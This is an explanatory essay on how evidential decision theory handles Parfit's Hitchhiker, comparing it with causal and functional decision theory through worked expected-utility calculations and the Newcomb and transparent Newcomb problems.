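# Evidential Decision Theory in Parfit's Hitchhiker

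## Parfit's Hitchhiker and the terms needed to analyse it

Parfit's Hitchhiker is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and what it wants. A traveller is stranded in a desert with no money on her. A driver who is very good at spotting lies offers her a ride to town in return for a payment on arrival, but will drive off if her promise to pay is a lie. Once she reaches town, she has already had the ride and nothing compels her to pay.

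The case bears on several theories of rational choice, including evidential decision theory (EDT). Under EDT, one should choose the action with the best expected outcome, calculated using probabilities conditional on taking that action. Loosely, an agent that follows EDT does whatever it would be gladdest to learn it had done. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) argue that such an agent would refuse to pay in town, could not hide this from the driver in the desert, and would die there. They use the case to recommend their own rival theory. Their claim about EDT depends on conditions that are easy to overlook, and someone who accepts the claim can still deny that it counts against EDT.

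### Parfit's story

Derek Parfit's original story, told in the first person in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), is about a driver rather than a hitchhiker. The narrator's car breaks down in a desert at midnight. He stops the only other driver around, a stranger, and offers a great reward for a lift home. He has nothing to pay with now, so he promises to pay when they get there.

The speaker is transparent, meaning that he cannot lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He also knows that he is "never self-denying", Parfit's term for someone who never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, handing over the reward would be worse for him than keeping it, so he knows that he would break his promise. The stranger can see that he knows this, and the speaker spends the night in the desert. If he had been trustworthy, meaning disposed to keep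 his promises even when doing so would be worse for him, the stranger would have driven him home.

Someone who is never self-denying never acts against what he believes to be his own interest. This is a weaker trait than selfishness. If he loves his family, his interests depend partly on how their lives go, so helping them may be what is best for him. He may also act on passing desires without asking what he gains by it.

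Parfit was asking whether the self-interest theory defeats itself, not comparing EDT with other theories. On this theory, each person has one supremely rational ultimate aim, which is that his own life go as well as possible for him. Parfit calls a theory "indirectly individually self-defeating" when a person who tries to achieve the aims it gives him achieves them, on the whole, worse than he otherwise would.

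This can happen through incompetence. A man who steals whenever he expects to get away with it may keep getting caught and end up worse off than if he had been honest. Parfit sets such cases aside because the fault lies with the thief, not the theory. He is interested in cases where a person always chooses the best act open to him and still does worse than he would have done with a different character, because the harm comes from his disposition rather than his acts.

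His other example is Kate, a writer whose strongest desire is that her books be as good as possible. She works herself into exhaustion and depression, which is bad for her, but if she cared less about the books, her work would bore her, and that would be worse. The example works only if happiness is what makes a life go well. Someone who thinks a good life is one in which you get what you most want can reply that Kate's overwork is good for her, since it improves the books. Parfit uses the breakdown in the desert to avoid this objection, because on any plausible account of self-interest, a man who would rather be at home is worse off spending the night beside his car.

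Parfit does not conclude from this that the self-interest theory is false, because the theory implies that people ought to become trustworthy, if they can, when that would make their lives go best. The man in the desert suffers because of a disposition that the theory did not require him to have. Parfit compares him to a patient who dies after ignoring his doctor's advice to move to a healthier climate, and whose death is not the doctor's fault. Parfit also denies that the benefits of being trustworthy show that keeping the promise would itself be rational.

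### The version in use now

Yudkowsky and Soares give a later, more precise version of the story with higher stakes. The agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers a ride to the city if the agent will withdraw $1,000 on arrival and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce this but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Being left behind is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. There are three possible outcomes, valued relative to a free ride to safety, which counts as zero.

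| Outcome | Value to the traveller |
|---|---|
| Reaches town and keeps the money | $0 |
| Reaches town and pays | −$1,000 |
| Left in the desert | −$1,000,000 |

There is no row for a traveller who stays in the desert and pays, since she never reaches the cash machine. She still has a disposition, meaning what she would do if she reached town. The driver is trying to find out about this disposition indirectly. The traveller knows what she would do, and the driver reads that knowledge when she speaks. A traveller who was wrong about herself could promise sincerely, pass the test, and then not pay. The standard version excludes this by assuming that the traveller is clever enough to foresee her own conduct.

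The 99% figure also needs some interpretation, because a lie detector can miss a lie or mistake an honest answer for one. On the simplest reading, the driver is equally reliable with lies and honest answers. A traveller who would pay, and says so, then gets the ride 99 times in 100, while one who would refuse but promises anyway gets it once in 100. Parfit's speaker had no chance of getting a ride by lying, because his face or voice always gave the lie away. Letting the driver make occasional mistakes brings probabilities into the problem, and they matter a good deal.

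These numbers vary between versions of the problem. In a forum post called *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, the ride costs $100 and the driver is an expert on facial expressions. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) also uses $1,000 and $1,000,000. That paper and the one by Yudkowsky and Soares both date the problem to 1986, but Parfit's book came out in 1984.

Isolating the problem requires removing the ordinary reasons people have for paying their debts. The driver cannot sue. The traveller cannot sign a contract or make any other binding commitment, which is a step taken now that would make the later payment certain whatever she then preferred. Her reputation is not at stake either, because the two will never meet again and nobody in town will hear what happened.

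The hardest assumption for readers to keep in mind is that the traveller places no value on honesty or gratitude. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that moral overtones sway people's judgement of the case, since a traveller who refuses to pay betrays someone who saved her life. If she valued keeping her word at $5,000, paying in town would leave her better off by her own standards, and there would be no puzzle. Rational choice theory does not require her to be indifferent to such things. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* points out, a person can maximise expected utility and still prefer giving money to charity over spending it on lavish dinners. The case stipulates her indifference so that paying is a pure loss once she is safe.

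The dollars stand for utility, a number that measures how strongly an agent prefers an outcome. Real money doesn't measure this well, because an extra thousand dollars matters much more to a poor person than to a millionaire. We can ignore how rich the traveller is if we treat the sums as utility. Being left in the desert is then a thousand times as bad for her as paying.

### Probability, expected utility and the two theories

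A probability here is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. A conditional probability is the degree of belief that is appropriate for one thing on the supposition that another is true. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates how conditional probabilities enter into a decision. A student is deciding whether to study for an exam. She is 90% confident that she will pass if she studies and 20% confident that she will pass if she doesn't. She wants to pass, but she also wants to have some fun, so she assigns these utilities.

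| | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 1 | −8 |
| Doesn't study | 5 | −2 |

The 90% is the probability of passing conditional on studying, written P(pass | study). By definition it is a ratio:

P(pass | study) = P(pass and study) / P(study)

Suppose the student gives probability 0.5 to studying and 0.45 to both studying and passing. Her probability of passing given that she studies is then 0.45 divided by 0.5, or 0.9. In effect, she discards every possibility in which she doesn't study and works out the share of the rest in which she passes. The division is undefined when P(study) is zero, so on this definition an agent who is certain she won't do something has no probabilities conditional on doing it.

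The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by each outcome's probability given the act.

- Studying: (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × −8) = 0.1
- Not studying: (0.2 × 5) + (0.8 × −2) = −0.6

So she should study. The conditional probabilities matter because her chance of passing depends on whether she studies. If she ignored them, she might reason that studying would spoil her fun for nothing whether she is going to pass or fail, and wrongly conclude that she should go out.

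But "her chance depends on what she does" can mean two things, and theories of rational choice differ on which one matters. Studying is evidence that she will pass, and it also helps cause her to pass. These usually go together, but they need not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. If it lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will also land heads, though the first toss does not influence the second.

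Causal decision theory (CDT), the main rival to EDT, is the view that one should choose the action whose causal effects are best in expectation. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, describe EDT as valuing an act by how far it indicates good outcomes, and CDT as valuing it by how far it causes them. Both are theories of maximising expected utility, and they differ only in which probabilities are used as weights. Followers of EDT use ordinary conditional probabilities, as in the student's calculation. They compute the act's news value, which is the expected utility the agent assigns to the world on learning that it performs the act. A follower of CDT would reach the same answer in the student's case, since studying is good news about the exam precisely because it improves her chances.

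The hitchhiker's payment comes after the ride, so it cannot cause the ride. It might still be a sign of something good, depending on what she already knows when she considers paying.

### One question in the desert, another in town

The story contains two questions that are easy to confuse. In the desert, the traveller has to consider whether she can truthfully say that she will pay, which requires her to predict her own behaviour. She doesn't have the money with her, so she can only say that she will pay, and the driver has to judge whether she means it. She also doesn't know yet whether she will ever reach the town.

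In town, at the cash machine, she has to choose whether to pay. She knows that the driver believed her and that she has survived, and her choice now affects only who ends up with $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares pose their problem at this point, asking whether the agent should pay given that she has reached the city.

Parfit considers the objection that the traveller could decide in the desert to keep his promise, since deciding this would be better for him and the driver would then trust him. Parfit replies that nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do. The traveller knows that paying will be worse for him once he is home, and that he never does what is worse for him. Nothing he tells himself in the desert counts as a decision to pay, because he does not expect it to change what he does at home. If he could decide to pay, he would not be what Parfit calls "never self-denying".

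A traveller in town can make the opposite mistake by reasoning that she should pay because those who refuse die in the desert. When she was in the desert, that was an excellent reason to want to be the sort of person who pays. But she is now in town and alive, so anyone who thinks the reason still applies has to explain how.

The two questions are nonetheless connected, because the driver acts on her answer in the desert, and an honest answer can only report what she would do in town. Whether she gets the ride therefore depends on what she would do at the cash machine, so the analysis has to start there and work backwards.

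## How evidential decision theory values an action

An agent who follows EDT decides whether to pay at the cash machine based on how much she would value the news that she pays. The idea of valuing an action as news comes from Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965). In Jeffrey's framework, as *An Introduction to Evidential Decision Theory* explains, actions, states of the world and outcomes are all propositions, which are claims that are either true or false. "You eat the ice cream" is a proposition, and so is "the ice cream is poisonous". An agent can have a degree of belief in either, and learning that either is true might please or dismay her. The first differs only in that she can choose whether to make it true.

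She can therefore value an action in the way she would value any other piece of news. On learning that she is going to eat the ice cream, she would update, which means replacing her probabilities with probabilities conditional on what she has learned. The action's news value is the expected utility she would then calculate:

News value of A = Σ P(o | A) × U(o)

Here A is the action, o is an outcome, U(o) is the utility of that outcome, and Σ means that the agent adds up the results for every possible outcome. In *Evidential Decision Theory* (2021), Ahmed defends EDT and states its rule as "Do what you most want to learn that you will do." The agent uses her current probabilities to work out in advance how good it would be to learn that she will take each action.

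In one of Ahmed's examples, a man must bet on one of two horses. He is 75% confident that Red Cadeaux will win and 25% confident that Dunaden will. His bet is not evidence about the horses, so he can use the same probabilities whichever way he bets. That would change if he had watched both horses train, forgotten the details and come away with a hunch. Betting on Dunaden would then be weak evidence that Dunaden had looked fast, and his probability that Dunaden wins, given that he bets on it, would rise above 25%. EDT considers what an action is evidence for as well as what it causes. Ahmed says this makes the theory stranger than people might expect, because most of us assume that an account of how to act must give a special place to what our actions cause.

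### What the agent has already observed

The formula above leaves out what the agent has seen before she chooses. Yudkowsky and Soares include it explicitly. They write x for everything she has observed, a for an action, and V for the utility of whatever outcome she ends up with. An agent who follows EDT chooses the action a that maximises the expected value of V given x and a:

E(V | x, a) = Σ P(o | x, a) × U(o)

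Conditioning on x removes every possibility in which she observes something else. She then compares her actions using only the possibilities that remain.

This can reverse the recommendation, as it would for the student deciding whether to study for her exam. Studying had the higher expected utility because it raised her chance of passing. Suppose that before deciding she reads an announcement that the exam is cancelled and everyone passes. Her probability of passing is now 1 whether she studies or not. Passing after studying is worth 1 to her and passing after a night out is worth 5, so she should go out. Her utilities and her decision rule haven't changed, but the outcomes in which she fails, which were her only reason to study, no longer appear in the sum.

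Something similar happens in Parfit's Hitchhiker. At the cash machine, x includes the fact that the traveller has reached town, so the sum excludes every possibility in which the driver left her behind, however likely it once was and however much worse than losing $1,000. In the desert, the sum still includes those possibilities. An agent can therefore apply EDT correctly in both places and value the same payment differently in each.

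### Effects and indications

An action can be good news because it helps cause good things, or because it is a sign that good things are already in place. Isaacs and Levinstein separate these by dividing the facts into C, everything the action influences, and K, everything else, including the whole past and anything in the future that would be the same whatever the agent did. They then write the value of an action A under each theory as follows, where u is the utility of the combined result.

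- EDT: Σ over K of P(K | A) × [Σ over C of P(C | K, A) × u(K, C, A)]
- CDT: Σ over K of P(K) × [Σ over C of P(C | K, A) × u(K, C, A)]

In both theories, the part in square brackets is the value of doing A if the facts outside the agent's influence are K. The theories differ only in how they weight each K. EDT uses the probability of K given that she does A, while CDT uses the unconditional probability of K, because nothing she does now can alter K. When A is no evidence about K, the two weights are equal and the theories agree, as they do about the horse race.

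Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference with an agent who may pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If we learn that she took the $1, we should suspect that she had a good reason, such as a stranger nearby who is buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if she had taken the $1 with everything else unchanged, she would have been poorer. The stranger's presence is part of K, and is much more probable given that she takes the $1 than given that she doesn't. EDT still doesn't recommend taking the $1 in the hope that there is such a stranger, because the agent normally knows whether she has seen one, and that knowledge is part of x.

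Followers of CDT have to be careful about what they put into K. In David Lewis's version of the theory, which Khan (2023) compares with Jeffrey's in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, the agent divides the possibilities into "dependency hypotheses", each a complete account of whether and how outcomes depend causally on what she does now. Jeffrey's formula doesn't require this care because, as Khan notes, it gives an action the same value however the agent divides up the possibilities.

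### Newcomb's problem

The best-known case in which the theories disagree is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already predicted her choice and put the million in box B only if the prediction was that she would take box B alone. Nobody will touch the boxes before she chooses.

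| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Takes only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Given that she takes only box B, the probability that it is full is 0.99. Given that she takes both, it is 0.01. The news values are therefore:

- Only box B: (0.99 × $1,000,000) + (0.01 × $0) = $990,000
- Both boxes: (0.01 × $1,001,000) + (0.99 × $1,000) = $11,000

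(Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for the first of these figures. It is a slip, and they give $990,000 for the same odds later in the paper.)

An agent who follows EDT leaves the $1,000 behind. She would do the same with a far worse predictor, because taking only box B has the higher news value whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

These calculations assume that she isn't certain what she will do. If she were certain of taking both boxes, she would have no probabilities conditional on taking only one. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of EDT, she ignores any action to which she assigns probability zero, so she would take both. They consider this a weakness of EDT, since an agent with sufficiently extreme beliefs about her own behaviour could end up doing anything.

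Under CDT, the agent should take both boxes. Box B is already full or empty, and her choice can't change which. If p is her probability that it is full, she expects p × $1,000,000 from taking it alone and exactly $1,000 more from taking both, whatever p is. But a good predictor can follow this reasoning too, so agents who reason this way usually find box B empty and leave with $1,000.

If the agent starts out with no idea what she will choose, she gives box B a 50% chance of being full. From this starting point, we can see how much of each action's news value comes from its effects and how much from what it indicates.

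| | Value from effects, with box B at 50% | Change due to what the choice indicates | News value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only box B | $500,000 | +$490,000 | $990,000 |
| Both boxes | $501,000 | −$490,000 | $11,000 |

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 if only the effects of the choice count. The evidence the choice provides favours taking one box by $980,000. The two sides agree on these numbers but disagree about whether that evidence should count.

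Causal decision theorists hold that when an act's effects conflict with what it indicates, the agent should go by the effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a good decision aims to produce a good outcome, not evidence of one.

Defenders of EDT can reply that a causal agent in this position bases her choice on payoffs she has no reason to expect. If she takes both boxes, she should expect about $11,000, not $501,000. Carlsmith, in *Can you control the past* (2021), thinks a powerful argument for EDT is that it compares actions by the utility an agent should expect if she performs them. He also imagines playing Newcomb's problem many times with toy money before the real game. Every time he takes one box, it is full, and every time he takes both, the opaque one is empty, even when he lunges for the second box at the last moment. By the time he plays with real money, he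 thinks, it will feel as though only two results are possible, a million dollars for taking one box and a thousand for taking both.

Carlsmith grants that followers of CDT can reply that each time he took one box, he could also have had the other $1,000 in front of him. Isaacs and Levinstein also see the appeal of both positions. It can seem odd to let an act bear on facts it can't affect. But anyone who wants to know how well an act A would turn out should surely look at the possibilities in which she performs it, where the probability of K is P(K | A).

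### Screening off

The choice in Newcomb's problem is evidence about box B only because the agent doesn't know what the box contains. Khan mentions a variation in which the player feels a tickle in his left little finger if, and only if, the million is in the box. A player who feels the tickle knows the box is full. His choice can't make this more or less likely, so taking one box is worth $1,000,000 to him and taking both is worth $1,001,000. If he feels no tickle, he knows the box is empty, so taking one box is worth $0 and taking both is worth $1,000. Either way, EDT recommends taking both.

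The tickle screens off the player's choice from the contents of the box. In general, a known fact T screens off an action A from another fact S when, given T, the action no longer changes the probability of S:

P(S | A and T) = P(S | T)

In the simplest case, the agent already knows S. If she is certain of S, she assigns probability 0 to the possibilities in which S is false, including those in which she does A. The probability of S given A is therefore also 1, for any action A that she thinks she might perform. Her action can't give her evidence about S, because she is already certain of it. This is why an agent who follows EDT also takes both boxes in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, in which she can see into box B.

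Strong evidence is not always enough to screen off an action. Suppose the player feels a tickle 90% of the time when the box is full and 10% of the time when it is empty, and that the tickle is connected with his choice only through the contents of the box. Suppose he also started with even odds on the box being full. After feeling the tickle, he would be 99.9% confident that the box is full given that he takes only that box, and about 8% confident given that he takes both. His choice is still strong evidence of what the box contains, so under EDT he should still take one box.

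Screening off removes an action's value as evidence but doesn't change its effects. With a perfect tickle, the player's options differ only by the $1,000 in box A, so EDT and CDT agree. The traveller in town is in much the same position. She already knows that she has survived, so paying can't be evidence of it, but it would still cost her $1,000.

### Lewis and the ostrich

Lewis thought it was a mistake to value an action for what it merely indicates. In his paper *Causal Decision Theory* (1981), he objects that a theory like Jeffrey's recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news", because the agent seeks good news about matters she cannot control. Isaacs and Levinstein quote his remark that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational". Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News* (2020), takes the complaint to be that EDT favours acts that give good news about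 the world even when they make the world worse than the alternatives would. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box is good news about box B, but it leaves the agent $1,000 poorer than taking both would, whatever box B contains.

The ostrich instead suggests hiding from bad news, which Carlsmith points out is surprisingly hard for a rational agent to do. Managing the news is fine when you can influence the events themselves, as when someone works harder because she wants to hear that she is getting a promotion. But when you can't, the obvious tricks don't work. In one of Carlsmith's examples, you are 70% confident of something that a newspaper reports, and you remain 70% confident if you leave the paper unread or scribble on it.

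Shredding it would do no better. Suppose a woman is 70% confident that the paper reports a disaster. If she reads it, she expects to become certain of the disaster with probability 0.7 and certain that there was none with probability 0.3, which averages out at the 70% she has now. Shredding the paper isn't evidence that the disaster didn't happen, so under EDT she gains nothing by it. She also loses any use she could have made of the information. (This assumes that she doesn't expect the information to lead her into worse choices later.)

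A pill that made her believe everything was wonderful would be no more attractive. EDT uses the probabilities she has now, conditional on taking the pill, rather than the high probability she would give to good outcomes after taking it. People who take such pills don't live in better worlds than people who don't. If she would enjoy feeling cheerful, that is a real benefit, but the pill causes it, so CDT counts it too.

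Whether EDT is ostrich-like depends on what the word means. According to Isaacs and Levinstein, Ahmed distinguishes several senses. In some, all the standard decision theories are ostrich-like, and in others not even EDT is. Ahmed prefers to reserve the word for a theory that would recommend manipulating one's beliefs directly, for example by taking the pill, and EDT does not recommend this.

Isaacs and Levinstein agree about the pill and don't want to argue over the definition. They think Lewis was right about EDT but that Newcomb's problem doesn't prove it, both because philosophers still disagree about whether to take one box or two and because an agent can take one box without managing the news. Under functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares recommend, she asks what would happen if her decision procedure gave a different answer. The predictor's forecast depends on that procedure,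 so it counts as something she influences and no longer belongs to K. The formula is otherwise the same as CDT's, with P(K) as the weight, but it favours taking one box. To show that EDT mismanages the news, critics need a case in which only EDT gives the wrong answer, and they have built several.

In Parfit's Hitchhiker, a traveller who follows EDT keeps her money once she is in town, because paying would not be a sign of anything good that she doesn't already know. Lewis's complaint that an agent who follows EDT will give up money for a good sign therefore doesn't apply to this case.

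## What paying is worth in the desert and in town

While the traveller is still in the desert, she would be delighted to learn that she would pay. Once she reaches town, the same news would be slightly disappointing, though her preferences and decision rule have not changed. On Yudkowsky and Soares's figures, paying is better news than refusing by $979,010 in the desert and worse by $1,000 in town.

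### Disposition, reading and rescue

The calculation uses three variables: the traveller's disposition to pay or refuse if she reaches town, the driver's reading of that disposition, and whether she gets the ride. The reading is right 99% of the time for either disposition. The driver takes her if and only if the driver reads her as someone who would pay. Every traveller promises to pay, so those who would refuse are lying.

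Her disposition affects whether she gets the ride because she knows what she would do and can't hide it from the driver, who decides by reading her face. In *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, the driver might also ask whether she has really thought it through, and whether she is trying to think one thing now while knowing she will think another in town. She therefore can't pass the test just by not thinking it through.

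Rescue and a willingness to pay tend to go together, even though paying doesn't cause the rescue. Newcomb's problem has the same structure, since the agent's way of choosing causes both the prediction and the choice.

### The value of the news in the desert

Suppose the traveller, still in the desert, learns that she would pay. There is then a 99% chance that the driver reads her correctly, and she reaches town and loses $1,000. There is a 1% chance that the driver mistakes her honest promise for a lie and leaves her to die. If she learns instead that she would refuse, there is a 99% chance that the driver spots the lie and leaves her, and a 1% chance that she gets a free ride.

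- "I would pay": (0.99 × −$1,000) + (0.01 × −$1,000,000) = −$10,990
- "I would refuse": (0.01 × $0) + (0.99 × −$1,000,000) = −$990,000

Suppose the driver meets 2,000 stranded travellers one after another, and half of them would pay.

| | Reach town | Stay in the desert | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 who would pay | 990, losing $1,000 each | 10, losing $1,000,000 each | −$10,990 |
| 1,000 who would refuse | 10, losing nothing | 990, losing $1,000,000 each | −$990,000 |

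The even split is only for convenience. If payers were rare, they would still lose $10,990 on average, and refusers would still lose $990,000. Similarly, the two news values don't depend on how likely the traveller thought she was to pay, provided she wasn't certain either way.

Almost all of the $979,010 gap comes from her chance of survival. Learning that she would pay, rather than refuse, raises this chance from 1% to 99%. Since she values dying as a $1,000,000 loss, the increase is worth $980,000. The expected cost of paying reduces this by $990, because she expects to make the $1,000 payment 99% of the time.

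Because so much is at stake, "I would pay" is the better news whenever the driver's accuracy is above about 50.03%, slightly better than a coin toss. *Parfit's Hitchhiker* argues, without the arithmetic, that a driver who is fairly good at reading faces is accurate enough if the traveller values the improvement in her chances at more than $1,000.

These figures rank how welcome it would be for her to learn that she is a payer or that she is not. They do not rank actions open to her in the desert, since she cannot pay or refuse until she reaches the cash machine. Unless she can commit herself in advance to paying, she can only hope that she is a payer. A traveller who follows CDT would hope so just as strongly, because she also wants to survive and thinks it 99% likely that she will if she is a payer. CDT and EDT differ over which actions to choose, but they agree on how to work out how welcome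 a piece of news would be.

### The value of paying in town

At the cash machine, the traveller has observed that she is in town. Under EDT, she conditions on this before comparing her options. It helps to write out both values in full first, leaving the probabilities as symbols.

- Paying: P(town | pay) × (−$1,000) + P(desert | pay) × (−$1,000,000)
- Refusing: P(town | refuse) × $0 + P(desert | refuse) × (−$1,000,000)

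In the desert, P(town | pay) was 0.99 and P(town | refuse) was 0.01. Now that she has arrived, both are 1. The probability that she is still in the desert is 0 whichever action she takes, so the second term in each line disappears.

- Paying: (1 × −$1,000) + (0 × −$1,000,000) = −$1,000
- Refusing: (1 × $0) + (0 × −$1,000,000) = $0

She should therefore refuse. She still thinks that dying in the desert would be a thousand times worse than paying, but this preference now has nothing to act on. The advantage of paying over refusing can be written as a single expression:

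[P(town | pay) − P(town | refuse)] × $1,000,000 − P(town | pay) × $1,000

In the desert, the expression in square brackets was 0.98, and the result was $980,000 − $990. In town, the expression is 1 − 1, or zero, so only the cost remains. That cost has risen from $990 to $1,000 because there is no longer any chance that the driver will leave her behind and save her the expense.

In the crowd of travellers, conditioning on arrival means excluding everyone who stayed in the desert. That leaves 990 people who pay and lose $1,000, and 10 who refuse and lose nothing, so refusers do better in town. In the desert, payers and refusers do equally badly, since they all lose $1,000,000. Yet payers do far better overall, because many more of them reach town. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. An agent who follows EDT uses the overall comparison when she doesn't know which group she is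 in, and the comparison within her group when she does.

Her choice in town is still evidence of whether the driver read her correctly. The driver took her because the reading was that she would pay, so the reading was right if she pays and wrong if she refuses. If she started with even odds on her own disposition, she would arrive 99% confident that the driver had read her correctly, because 990 of the 1,000 travellers who reach town are payers. Learning that she refuses would reduce that confidence to zero.

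Evidence of a misreading would be bad news in the desert, where a misreading can leave an honest traveller to die. But by refusing in town, she learns that the driver believed a false promise to pay. She has already been rescued because of that mistake, and nothing else she cares about depends on whether the driver was wrong. She would have a reason to pay if she had bet $5,000 that the driver was right about her, but the standard case includes no such bet.

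The same starting odds would also make her 99% confident that she is about to pay. This is no reason to pay under EDT, which ranks actions by the outcome she should expect if she takes them, not by how likely she is to take them. She should expect to be $1,000 worse off if she pays than if she refuses. If she is clever enough to see this, she won't have started with even odds. She will have known in the desert that she would refuse, so if she does reach town, she can be almost certain that the driver made a mistake.

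### Why causal decision theory gives the same answer

CDT also tells the traveller to refuse, and it gives the same two values. The rescue is in the past, so paying can't cause it. *Parfit's Hitchhiker* describes a causal traveller who thinks that nothing she does now can put her back in the desert, and an evidential traveller who thinks that paying would give her no further good news about being in the city, since she can already see that she is there.

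EDT and CDT agree in town because, in Isaacs and Levinstein's formulas, they differ only in how they weight K, the facts that the agent doesn't influence. In town, the only part of K that matters to her is whether the driver took her, and both theories give a weight of 1 to the fact that he did. Isaacs and Levinstein also say that EDT picks the act with the best distribution over outcomes, while CDT picks the act with the best distribution when everything outside the agent's control is held fixed. She already knows that the driver took her, so holding that fact fixed makes no difference.

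In Newcomb's problem, the agent doesn't know what is in box B, so her choice can still be evidence about it, and evidential and causal decision theory disagree.

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, quotes a version of Newcomb's problem by the philosopher James Joyce that makes the role of knowledge easy to see. On Monday, as you walk to the bank, a rich psychologist who predicts people's choices very accurately offers you a thousand-dollar bill. Last Friday the psychologist predicted whether you would take it, and paid $1,000,000 into your account if the prediction was that you wouldn't.

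If you haven't seen your balance, EDT recommends turning down the bill, because doing so is strong evidence that you are a millionaire. Greene then changes the story so that the psychologist first tells you whether the money is in your account. EDT now recommends taking the bill, whichever answer you get. CDT recommends taking it in both versions. The two theories therefore disagree only while you don't know your balance, and the traveller in town is like someone who already knows it.

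### The transparent Newcomb problem

Greene's variation is a form of the transparent Newcomb problem, in which the agent can see into both boxes before she chooses. (As Greene notes, Parfit used the word differently, for an agent whom others can predict.)

Yudkowsky and Soares credit the problem to Gary Drescher, who described it in 2006. Box A contains $1,000. The predictor put $1,000,000 in box B if and only if it predicted that the agent would leave box A behind on seeing both boxes full. The agent sees that both are full. Should she take both or only box B?

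The predictor's rule has to be based on what the agent would do on seeing box B full. Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, a page from an online reference wiki, explains that a simpler rule, "fill box B if the agent will end up taking only box B", would be impossible to follow with some agents. An agent might take both boxes if B were full but only B if it were empty. Filling B would then break the rule because she would take both, and leaving it empty would break the rule because she would take only B. The hitchhiker's case avoids this difficulty because she can pay only if she has had the ride.

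For an agent who sees that box B is full, EDT's values are:

- Both boxes: $1,001,000
- Only box B: $1,000,000

CDT gives the same figures, so both theories tell her to take both boxes. In the original problem, EDT favoured taking one box by $979,000, but once she has seen inside the box, it favours taking both by $1,000.

The predictor has to be fallible for the calculation to work. If the agent were certain that the predictor never made mistakes, then on seeing a full box she would give probability zero to taking both, and she would have no probabilities conditional on taking both. In Arbital's version, the predictor has been right in a couple of dozen games, or is right 99% of the time. An agent who imagines taking both boxes can then conclude that the predictor has made a first mistake, rather than that her eyes are deceiving her and the box is empty. The 1% error rate in the hitchhiker's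 case likewise lets the traveller suppose that she refuses to pay without doubting that she has arrived.

Arbital also points out that the predictor's record can only be checked against people who saw a full box. Some who saw an empty one have protested that they would have left the $1,000 behind if the box had been full, but they never faced that choice, so nobody can show that the predictor was wrong about them. The driver's record has the same gap. A traveller who dies in the desert never reaches the cash machine, so whether the driver was right about her depends only on what she would have done there.

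### How the two problems match

Yudkowsky and Soares say that taking one box here is "precisely equivalent" to paying the driver. The parts of the two stories correspond as follows.

| Parfit's Hitchhiker | Transparent Newcomb problem |
|---|---|
| The driver | The predictor |
| Reading the traveller's face | Predicting the agent's choice |
| Getting the ride | A full box B |
| Staying in the desert | An empty box B |
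| Seeing that she is in town | Seeing that box B is full |
| The $1,000 the driver wants | The $1,000 in box A |
| Paying | Leaving box A behind |
| Refusing | Taking both boxes |

The payoffs match too, though this is harder to see because one problem involves losses and the other gains. A traveller who gets to town and keeps her money ends up at $0, while an agent who takes two full boxes ends up at $1,001,000. A traveller who pays ends up at −$1,000, while an agent who takes only a full box B ends up at $1,000,000. A traveller who stays in the desert ends up at −$1,000,000, while an agent who finds box B empty can still collect $1,000 from box A. In each pair, the second figure is exactly $1,001,000 higher than the first. Adding the same amount to every outcome never changes which option has the higher expected utility, so the two sets of payoffs are equivalent under EDT.

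The values also match before the agent has observed anything. Suppose she is about to look into the boxes and would take the $1,000 if she found box B empty.

- "I would leave box A behind if B were full": (0.99 × $1,000,000) + (0.01 × $1,000) = $990,010
- "I would take both if B were full": (0.01 × $1,001,000) + (0.99 × $1,000) = $11,000

The difference is $979,010, just as it was in the desert. This is $10 more than in the original Newcomb problem, where an agent who takes only the opaque box gives up the $1,000 even when the predictor has mistakenly left that box empty. In the transparent version she can see the mistake and take the $1,000, much as a payer whom the driver wrongly leaves behind keeps her money.

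The idea of letting the agent see the contents is older than Drescher's book. Greene traces it to Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1981, first published in 1978). In their variant, the subject takes the contents of the opaque box and learns what they are before choosing whether to take the $1,000 from the other box. That order is even closer to the hitchhiker's, because the subject already has the main prize when deciding about the $1,000.

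Taking only the opaque box in one game but both transparent boxes in another can look inconsistent. *Riches and Rationality* (Gallow 2019) gives this position to Erica, a game show contestant who defends taking only the opaque box. In an earlier round, each contestant saw two transparent cups. The right cup always held $10, and the left cup held $100 only if the show's predictor had forecast that the contestant would take it alone. Another contestant, Fred, saw $100 in his left cup and took only that cup. Erica agrees that he should have taken both.

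Her defence is that people face the same choice only if they have the same options, evidence and desires. Someone who has seen what is in the cups has different evidence from someone who hasn't, so she sees no inconsistency in treating them differently. A follower of EDT can say the same about the traveller, whose evidence changes when she arrives in town.

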